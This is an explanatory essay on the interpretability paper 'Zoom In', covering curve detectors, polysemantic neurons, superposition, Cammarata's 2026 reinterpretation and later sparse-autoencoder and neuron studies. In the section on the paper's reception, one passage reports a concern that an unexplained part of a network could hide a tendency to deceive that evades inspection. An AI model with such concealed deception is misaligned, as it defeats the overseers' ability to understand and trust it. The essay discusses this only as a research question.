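# "Zoom In" (2020): Olah and colleagues' case for interpretability as a natural science

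## The essay's three claims and its case for a natural science

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* is an essay about the inner workings of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter wrote it while working at OpenAI. They published it on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah had helped to found. The essay opened Distill's Circuits thread, an experimental series of short articles and commentary whose contributors set out to study one image-recognition network neuron by neuron. It became an early landmark of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by working out the computations inside it.

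### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle", through a long series of simple sums. The unit that does one of these sums is a neuron. It multiplies each number coming from earlier neurons by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The number it passes on is its activation:

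a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the activations of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the errors. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, people have to find out afterwards what any given neuron has come to respond to.

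The essay's examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. It has around 10,000 neurons. Each is applied at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is usually a small grid of weights, such as five by five. The grid shows where the earlier neuron has to fire for the later one to respond.

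The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on all the others.

### The three claims

Olah and colleagues put forward three claims:

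1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." Researchers can study and understand these rigorously too.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the claim of universality.

The glossary defines a feature broadly, as any function that turns the input into a single number. In the essay, features are directions, and often just individual neurons. A *meaningful* feature is one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear, even if it does so noisily. Every layer has infinitely many directions, and presumably most of them match nothing anyone could name. The first claim is therefore stronger than its wording suggests, because it means that the features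 one finds in a trained network are typically meaningful and that single neurons are often the right place to look. The essay acknowledges exceptions, chiefly polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

A circuit is a set of features in the network, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weights that connect them. If the features are single neurons, these are the network's own weights. If they are directions in neighboring layers, the strength of the connection between two features is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers and n₁ and n₂ are the lists of coefficients that define the directions. A circuit is a small part of the network's actual computation, whereas most interpretability research at the time aimed at a simple explanation of a whole network's behavior.

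Olah and colleagues call the claims "deliberately speculative" and acknowledge that others had suggested versions of the first and third. They intend them both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to think of them. A network might contain much besides features and circuits, and looking for features and circuits might still be the most productive way to study it. This makes the claims well suited to guiding research but somewhat hard to refute as hypotheses, because a defender can respond to evidence against the empirical reading by retreating to the normative one.

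Olah and colleagues cite cell theory as their precedent for speculating this freely. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. New cells come from the division of existing ones, as Robert Remak found in the 1850s. The comparison supports the modest point that a claim stated strongly enough to be wrong can help start a field even if part of it fails. It gives no reason to expect the essay's claims to do as well as Schwann's, because many bold early theories led nowhere and are not cited as precedents. Olah and colleagues do not single out one of their own claims as likely to fail, though they think circuits research could survive the failure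 of only one, universality.

### Whether neurons mean anything

Researchers already disagreed about the first claim, though much of the disagreement was unpublished. Some considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial. Standard accounts of deep learning described networks as building a hierarchy of features, and several groups had published examples, including a neuron in a text model that tracked whether a product review was favorable. Others suspected that such cases were mistakes. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that ImageNet networks tend to favor texture over shape. A year later, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed that a model using only small patches of an image classified surprisingly well. Research on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no change, suggested that networks rely on patterns invisible to humans.

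Part of the trouble was that, as Olah and colleagues observe, people had no clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". On ordinary photographs, a neuron for dog fur and a neuron for dogs would behave almost identically. Olah (2023) later gave a clearer example in *Interpretability Dreams*. The layers just before a network's dog-head detector already contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A simple statistical classifier fitted to one of those layers will find a "dog detector" there, even though the network has not yet combined these features into one. Telling the cases apart requires testing unusual inputs, such as fur without a dog, or examining the weights.

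The six authors side with those who believe neurons can be understood, citing their experience from "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons". But their conclusion that the *typical* neuron is understandable is a claim about proportions, and they give no count to support it.

### The argument for a natural science

Interpretability researchers also had no agreed way of settling such a dispute. Olah and colleagues describe this situation using ideas from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what Kuhn called normal science, a community shares a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards for a good result. A community without one struggles to be productive. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a 2024 post, summarizes Kuhn's view that such a community gathers facts mostly at random. Interpretability in 2020 seemed to Olah and colleagues to be in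 this state. Its researchers did not agree on what to study or how to evaluate the results, and the essay quotes the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "I don't think we even have the right definitions."

Researchers from deep learning wanted to evaluate interpretability methods with a benchmark, a fixed test that would score each method, while those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both mainly measure whether a method is useful, but a useful method can still give a false account of how a network works. For example, a colored overlay marking the "important" pixels of a scan might make a doctor more careful, and so more accurate, even if it has little to do with how the network reached its answer.

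Olah was impatient with benchmarks before the essay. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gave his own interpretation of long exchanges with Olah. In this account, Olah thought that machine learning researchers pursued record scores by trial and error, and that jobs and tenure were awarded on that basis. He wanted many researchers to simply catalog what networks contain, and he founded Distill so that such work could earn academic credit.

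The essay instead proposes borrowing from natural science. Researchers would study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and make claims about it that observation could refute. Olah and colleagues think few people were doing this because a whole network is so complicated that it is hard to say anything reliably true about it, or even to formalize which statements would be interesting. Small circuits avoid this difficulty, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Suppose researchers think a neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. Deleting the weights from the wheel neurons should then weaken its response to cars, and swapping the wheel and window weights should make it favor upside-down cars. If neither happens, the explanation is wrong. For a small enough circuit,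 whether the explanation is right even becomes a mathematical question, since researchers can inspect every number in the circuit.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) later made the standard more formal by turning three properties of an ideal circuit in a language model into testable hypotheses. The circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should destroy the model's ability to do the task, and it should contain no redundant connections.

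The six authors acknowledge that claims this rigorous are narrow in scope. A true statement about a dozen neurons is far from a statement about what the model will do. To connect the two, they assume, without proving it, that researchers could with enough effort break claims about a model's behavior down into claims about circuits. If so, circuits might serve as an "epistemic foundation" for the whole field. The authors introduce this with "it seems like", and the caution is warranted. Even for their best-studied neurons, they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and a behavior could depend on thousands of such small contributions added together.

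Olah returned to the idea in 2023 with a comparison to mathematics and software. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms and programmers rarely write machine instructions, but both can check a higher-level claim by going down to that level. The comparison shows what a foundation would be for, but it is a weaker reason to expect one, because a compiler guarantees that a program and its machine code correspond, while training gives no such guarantee between a circuit and a description of the model's behavior. Olah called the essay's hopes "extremely speculative". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he still listed getting from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model as an open problem.

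Lee Sharkey (2025) disputes the diagnosis from Kuhn in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He argues that the field had a paradigm all along, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units represent things. Finding the images that most excite a neuron is essentially what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with animals' brains in 1959, and switching off part of a network is similar to cooling or burning part of a brain. Sharkey allows that interpretability looks different when seen as a branch of machine learning, where it did have to fight for recognition. His objection does little to weaken the essay's recommendation, since Olah and colleagues openly borrow their standards of evidence from neuroscience. But it makes the proposal less new, and it gives a reason for caution, because in Sharkey's view computational neuroscience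 has not made a great deal of progress with these same tools.

### Hooke's microscope

Much of the essay's evidence is pictures, and Olah and his coauthors sensed some anxiety among their colleagues that such work was too qualitative to count as science. They respond with the example of the microscope, which languished as a scientific instrument for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that changed biology.

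This shows that a qualitative result can matter, but it offers no way to tell Hooke's drawings from an illusion. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn supplied a criterion they call the signal of structure: a pattern too intricate to be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Hooke's cells meet this criterion, and Olah and Jermyn argue that the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors do too. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, do not meet it, because most of their structure comes from the image itself. Quantitative results can also mislead. Olah and Jermyn recall a case in which summary statistics made one of their own team's methods look promising until they inspected the features.

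The criterion works even for a hand-picked example, since one undeniable cell is enough to show that cells exist. But because a single example can satisfy it, the criterion cannot establish how common such structure is, which the first claim depends on.

### What depends on universality

Olah and colleagues call their evidence for the third claim anecdotal. To show what would follow if it were false, they imagine a world in which every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins. Biologists there might give up on cells in general and study only the cells of a few important species. Similarly, if every animal had an unrelated anatomy, anatomists might study only humans and a couple of domestic animals.

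If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could make a "periodic table of visual features" and recognize its entries in one model after another. If it is mostly false, they would have to choose a handful of models that matter to society and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year". Some lessons might also carry over while others have to be relearned for each model. InceptionV1 was already an old network in 2020, and hardly anyone would spend thousands of hours studying its neurons for its own sake. The value of that work depends on how much of what people learn from it holds in other models.

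### The first reception

On the day the essay came out, Hubinger posted a link to it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He welcomed it as a big step towards the kind of science Olah had been describing to him, and thought its main merit was giving others specific, testable claims to build on.

The comments under his post addressed the unproved premise. One reader brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Each square's next state is trivial to predict, but there is no obvious way to know the state of the grid a million steps ahead except to run it. Another reader answered that a trained network differs from a random grid because it has learned from a world full of regularities, and may well reflect them. That is a fair reason to expect structure, but it doesn't show that people can use the structure to predict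 what the whole network will do.

A second worry was that researchers might learn to explain 95 percent of a network's weights while the rest contained something important, such as a tendency to deceive. One commenter proposed rebuilding the understood 95 percent as a separate program and measuring how much performance it loses. A large loss would count against the circuits approach. Other commenters disagreed over whether anything so significant could end up in the unexplained remainder unless some process actively concealed it.

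One commenter, who had not yet read the essay, thought the success of newer, very deep residual networks counted against its claims. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the running result and passes the sum along. To the commenter, these networks seemed to "massage" the data continuously instead of sorting it in steps that a person could follow. The essay partly answers this objection, since Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, so gradual correction and recognizable features can coexist. But curves are a simple feature that appears early. A complex feature in a residual network might build up gradually over dozens of layers, and the essay's definition of a circuit, which links features in adjacent layers, fits that case poorly.

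## Case studies of neurons and circuits in one vision model

The essay supports its first two claims with a handful of examples from InceptionV1. The most thorough concerns curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. Olah and colleagues found these neurons interesting because they lie between features that nearly everyone accepted, such as edges, and features that many researchers doubted, such as ears and faces. Many other neurons respond to circles, spirals, straight lines or sharp corners, but Olah and colleagues don't count these as curve detectors.

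### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

A neuron that fires on pictures of curves might be responding to something that tends to accompany curves. "Zoom In" offers seven arguments that the neurons respond to the curves themselves, each of which makes a different alternative explanation less likely.

Feature visualization adjusts an image until a neuron responds strongly, and for the proposed curve detectors it reliably produces curves. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the link between curves and firing is causal, not just a correlation. But these images look nothing like those in ImageNet, and the neuron might respond to something else in ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore examined the photographs that excite each neuron most, which contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that excite it moderately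 tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle. If the neuron also commonly responded to something else, a group of unrelated photographs should have appeared among these.

A neuron that fires for curves in photographs might be responding to the objects they belong to, such as balls, plates or animals. To separate the shape from the object, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied their orientation, curvature and background. The neurons fired only near the expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. The researchers also rotated photographs that excited one neuron. That neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. This is evidence against the possibility that the neurons detect different things that merely look alike to people. If one neuron responded to domes against the sky,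 for example, tilting the dome would not be expected to excite the neuron for the next orientation.

The remaining arguments use the weights. A neuron's incoming weights determine its response to every image, including those no one thought to test. The authors found a method for detecting curves in these weights and saw no sign of a second method, although the many smaller weights remained unexplained. They used the outgoing weights to check whether the rest of the network uses these neurons as curve detectors. The later neurons that depend on them respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if it does. Finally, the authors set new weights by hand, following their own explanation, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals, which would not have happened if the explanation had left out something essential.

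*Zoom In* acknowledges that its seven arguments don't rule out a rare secondary stimulus. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the Circuits thread, looked for one by classifying photographs at different levels of activation, including weak ones. Edges and angles do excite the neurons slightly, but *Curve Detectors* treats this as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. It concludes that the neurons have no meaningful second function, and that if they did have one, it would have to be rare.

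The same article states that the curve neurons together span all orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features that may be spread across several neurons in a layer, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. The known neurons do detect curves, but they may not be the network's complete set of curve detectors.

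### Reading the weights

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each curve detector in mixed3b.

The following grid is invented for illustration. The early neuron responds to short arcs shaped like the top of an arch, and the later neuron to a larger arch.

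```
-1  -1  -1  -1  -1
-1   2   2   2  -1
 2  -1  -1  -1   2
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

The 2s form an arch. If a large arch in the image makes the early neuron fire with strength 1 at those five positions, the later neuron receives 5 × 2 = 10. A straight line along the second row activates the early neuron less. If the early neuron fires with strength 0.4 at all five positions in that row, the later neuron receives 0.4 × (−1 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 1) = 1.6.

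A second early neuron responds to arcs of the opposite orientation, shaped like the bottom of a bowl. Its grid has −2 wherever the first has 2, and zeros elsewhere. If the bottom of a bowl lies on the three middle positions of the second row, it is nearly flat there, so it excites the arch neuron a little, say 0.4 at each position, which contributes 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4. But it fully excites the bowl neuron, which contributes 3 × (−2) = −6. The total is −3.6, so the later neuron outputs zero. Without the inhibition, the later neuron would have responded to the bowl as it would to a weak arch.

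The real weights follow this pattern. Between early and later detectors of the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero ones. They interpret this as a search for a "tangent curve" at each point along the larger curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one at every point. If the early detector is turned slightly relative to the later one, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two align better. The pattern also rotates with the orientation of the later detector. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this symmetry equivariant. Nobody built the symmetry into the weights, and it would be unlikely to arise by chance.

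These grids closely approximate the network's computation. InceptionV1 computes many of the connections in two stages, and Olah and colleagues multiply the stages together, which ignores a step between them where the network replaces negative values with zero.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the algorithm in detail and rebuilt it as an artificial network. "Zoom In" had already reported that hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the original neurons, but gave no figure for the match. The reconstruction is stronger evidence than a description because it shows that the understood part of the circuit is enough to produce most of the behavior. The many small weights that the explanation omits could still matter on unusual images.

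### A circuit for dog heads

The essay's main evidence that something similar holds for complex objects is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Over three of them, the network maintains two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. A final set of neurons then responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". Because of the mutual inhibition, the result is somewhat like the logical operation XOR, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds.

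The network's weights for recognizing dogs depend on where the parts appear. Neurons that respond to a head with a neck, for example, take input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this. A network could also recognize dogs by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, much as those who thought that networks rely on texture would predict.

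The evidence is thinner here than for curves. "Zoom In" mentions that parts of a head also influence the final neurons through more direct routes that bypass the two pathways, but it does not measure how much each route contributes. It also leaves the most decisive check, editing the weights, to a future article.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The essay's example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, a neuron in a later layer that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common and decided that they did not, because feature visualization showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

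Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for reading circuits from weights. Suppose a neuron that responds to five unrelated features feeds another neuron that also responds to five. The single weight, or small grid of weights, between them links 25 pairs of features. It might be positive because wheels help to detect cars, but if the first neuron also responds to whiskers, then whiskers will excite the second neuron too. The weight alone doesn't show which of the 25 connections are useful and which are side effects.

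Olah and colleagues used one circuit to explain why training would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. The layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars from their wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than feeding into another car detector as one would expect. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, they reasoned that the mixing was not a failure to tell cars from dogs and that it probably had some use. They named it superposition.

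"Zoom In" proposes that a model can save neurons by having features share them. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer could therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, as long as a little interference between features is acceptable.

A layer of 100 neurons that each detect a different dog feature could also represent a car by raising all 100 activations by 0.1. When a car appears, a later neuron with a weight of 0.1 from each would then receive 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If one dog feature appears at strength 1, the later neuron receives only 0.1, which a small negative constant could cancel. But if ten dog features appear together at that strength, it receives 1 and falsely detects a car. The method works only under the essay's condition that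 cars and many dog features rarely occur in the same place, and it also requires a later neuron that combines the activations.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote "Zoom In" with five others and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew both examples. He did so in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he describes as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He argues that the evidence that had persuaded much of the field, himself included, "was misread".

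Cammarata now says that 4e:55 detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes how he reached this conclusion. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and an optimizer maximizing a neuron's response tends to add whiskers and fur even if the neuron does not depend on them. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that the optimized images stayed closer to the way real photographs excite the neuron. They also looked at the images that push the neuron's sum furthest below zero. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat excite 4e:55, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

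The fireboat is better evidence than the fox because the V hypothesis predicts that the neuron responds to spray, while the idea that it detects cats and cars does not. The furry legs in the original visualization fit the V hypothesis less obviously, since only a pair of legs can form a V.

Cammarata also rejects the claim that the network stores cars in dog neurons. He and Olah found the circuit behind that claim in 2019, and he writes that it was the only one of its kind he ever saw. To his knowledge, nobody has since published a second. He says that "nothing reads that combination", so the later neuron that superposition requires does not exist. According to Leiphone, his team traced the signal and switched off parts of the circuit. They found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, so they respond to both cars and dogs seen from the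 front. The signal then passes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. If this is right, the network was grouping objects by pose, not storing cars in spare dog neurons. The absence of a second published circuit is weaker evidence, because much of the field had stopped looking for circuits among individual neurons.

### Retraining the network

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's old design, in which the deep layers trained poorly. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons in the improved version are easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had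 coarser features, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, small networks should be the messiest, so the result across sizes is evidence against superposition. But that result comes from new networks and does not prove that the old one was free of superposition. Cammarata's evidence about the old design comes from retraining it unchanged and watching the least legible neurons he could find develop. Step by step, they came to respond to things similar to those they already responded to, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In an example from Leiphone, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

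With a few intermediate steps, one can connect almost any two things after the fact, so a plausible chain from flowers to broccoli is weak evidence for this explanation by itself. The training record makes the explanation testable, because the intermediate steps have to appear there in the right order.

Leiphone also describes a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut mixed3b from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for separate orientations. The absence of superposition in this layer does not show that it is absent from a layer of 480 neurons, because superposition offers little benefit in a layer of ten. A space of 480 dimensions can hold 960 directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical, but among 20 directions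 in ten dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.23.

Evidence from sparse autoencoders is also divided. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that the autoencoders could split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into purer features, as expected under superposition. According to Leiphone, Cammarata instead found that the extracted features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

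Other researchers were less optimistic about the implications of this work. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three reactions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not consider it a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. As summarized, they object to the optimism Cammarata draws from the V shape and the pose neurons, but none of them disputes the findings themselves. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

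### The limits of feature visualization

The old and new readings of 4e:55 reach opposite conclusions from the same two kinds of evidence, optimized images and photographs. This casts some doubt on the claim in "Zoom In" that the two together are "already quite a strong argument" in the case of a dog-head neuron.

Later studies found problems with using either dataset examples or feature visualizations as evidence of what a neuron does. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from a different dataset. Two years later, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that they could alter a vision network so that feature visualization produced arbitrary pictures while the network behaved normally on ordinary photographs.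 They also found that optimized images and natural photographs take noticeably different paths through the layers of unaltered networks. A visualization shows what *can* activate a neuron, but this may have little to do with what normally activates it.

Some researchers responded by relying less on what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what each neuron in a language model contributes to the output, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off. The curve detectors already had support of this kind, since the drawn curves, the weights and the hand-built copy all agree without any optimized image, but the cat-and-car neuron did not. An equivalent test would be to draw plain V shapes in many sizes and colors, without any cat or car, and then trace which earlier neurons produce the response.

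## Language models: what the field took over and what surveys of neurons found

In 2021 Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where he and his colleagues applied the essay's program to language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They kept the terms "feature" and "circuit" and called their series of articles the Transformer Circuits Thread. That year they reverse-engineered small models that had no neurons. Models with neurons were harder because many of the neurons seemed to be polysemantic, which one article in the series called "a major blocker to further progress". Much of the later work addressed this problem. The team built toy models in 2022 to study why features might share neurons, and trained sparse autoencoders in 2023 to separate them. In 2025 it used separated features to trace the circuit behind a model's answer to a particular prompt. This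 still took researchers a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, contains the neurons. Both parts read from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, and add their results to it. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. Researchers can therefore describe a neuron by what makes it fire or by what it adds, and the two descriptions may differ.

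### Why features might share neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested the essay's explanation for polysemantic neurons on networks small enough to inspect completely. One such network receives five numbers, each the strength of an imaginary feature. It has to squeeze them into two dimensions and then recover all five:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The five columns of W are the directions the network assigns to the features. If several features are usually present at once, training keeps the two most important ones, at right angles, and drops the rest. If each feature is rare, training keeps all five and arranges them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions of length 1 then overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. When one feature appears at strength 1, each of its two neighbors receives a false signal of 0.31, which a small negative constant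 can cancel. The other two features receive −0.81, which becomes zero. Serious errors arise mainly when two features appear together, which seldom happens.

Superposition can therefore arise in training under the conditions the essay assumed. The toy networks don't show whether real language models meet those conditions, because the researchers chose the features and how rare they were.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with a single on-off neuron that has to predict which of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between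 two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for both. The Anthropic team had hoped to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models in which few neurons fire at once. This removed the superposition but did not make the neurons monosemantic.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and trained a second network to re-express its activations. The model was a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so researchers could infer little about the input from its firing.

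The second network, a sparse autoencoder, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the list of neuron activations, x, into a longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the active features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the list of weights that detects feature i, dᵢ is the direction of that feature among the neurons, with length 1, and b and cᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

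loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The other term penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each input with only a few features. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned a direction for each neuron, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a diagonal direction, (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly from the two neuron directions at strengths 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ, or from the diagonal alone at strength 5, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to use the diagonal, even if later parts of the model treat the two neurons separately, because the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with its activations.

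Bricken and colleagues used the model's output as an independent check on their interpretations of the features. When they switched features off or held them at a high value, the model's predictions changed as those interpretations implied. One feature responded to Hebrew script, although Hebrew did not appear among the top examples for any of the 512 neurons. When the team replaced the layer's activations with a version rebuilt from 4,096 features, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in loss that the layer provided.

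The autoencoder does not settle what the model's basic features are, however, because the number it finds depends on the number the researchers choose. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One with 4,096 had three, and larger autoencoders had still more. The researchers suspect that an ideal set of features exists and that small autoencoders merge features from it.

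Another doubt is whether the features come from the model or from the text it processes. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the features it found responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model's richer features thus reflect something it learned, but a feature that is easy to describe is not enough to show learning, since the shuffled model had some too.

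### From 0 out of 14 to 90 percent

Bricken and colleagues also checked how interpretable the typical neuron was. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The ranges included weak responses, because a neuron often seems to have one job when one looks only at its strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which means Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median for the feature ranges was 12.

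A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI automated this kind of judgment in the same year. A language model read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and wrote an explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. Cammarata writes that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

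Several studies from 2026 are much more favorable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". They kept the most influential neurons and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, which is about the same as the number of autoencoder features required. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from that output had to be about a hundred times larger.

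Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, including a group for Texas and another for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence about that group, but it is weak evidence about whether the other 234 neurons are equally readable, because the researchers chose the 23 for their descriptions.

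Cammarata's own estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

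In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), his Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others measured how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

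Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom contains whatever a specialized neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations, token by token, with values predicted from its description. For strong activations, the predicted values undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

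Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool Anthropic developed to show which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

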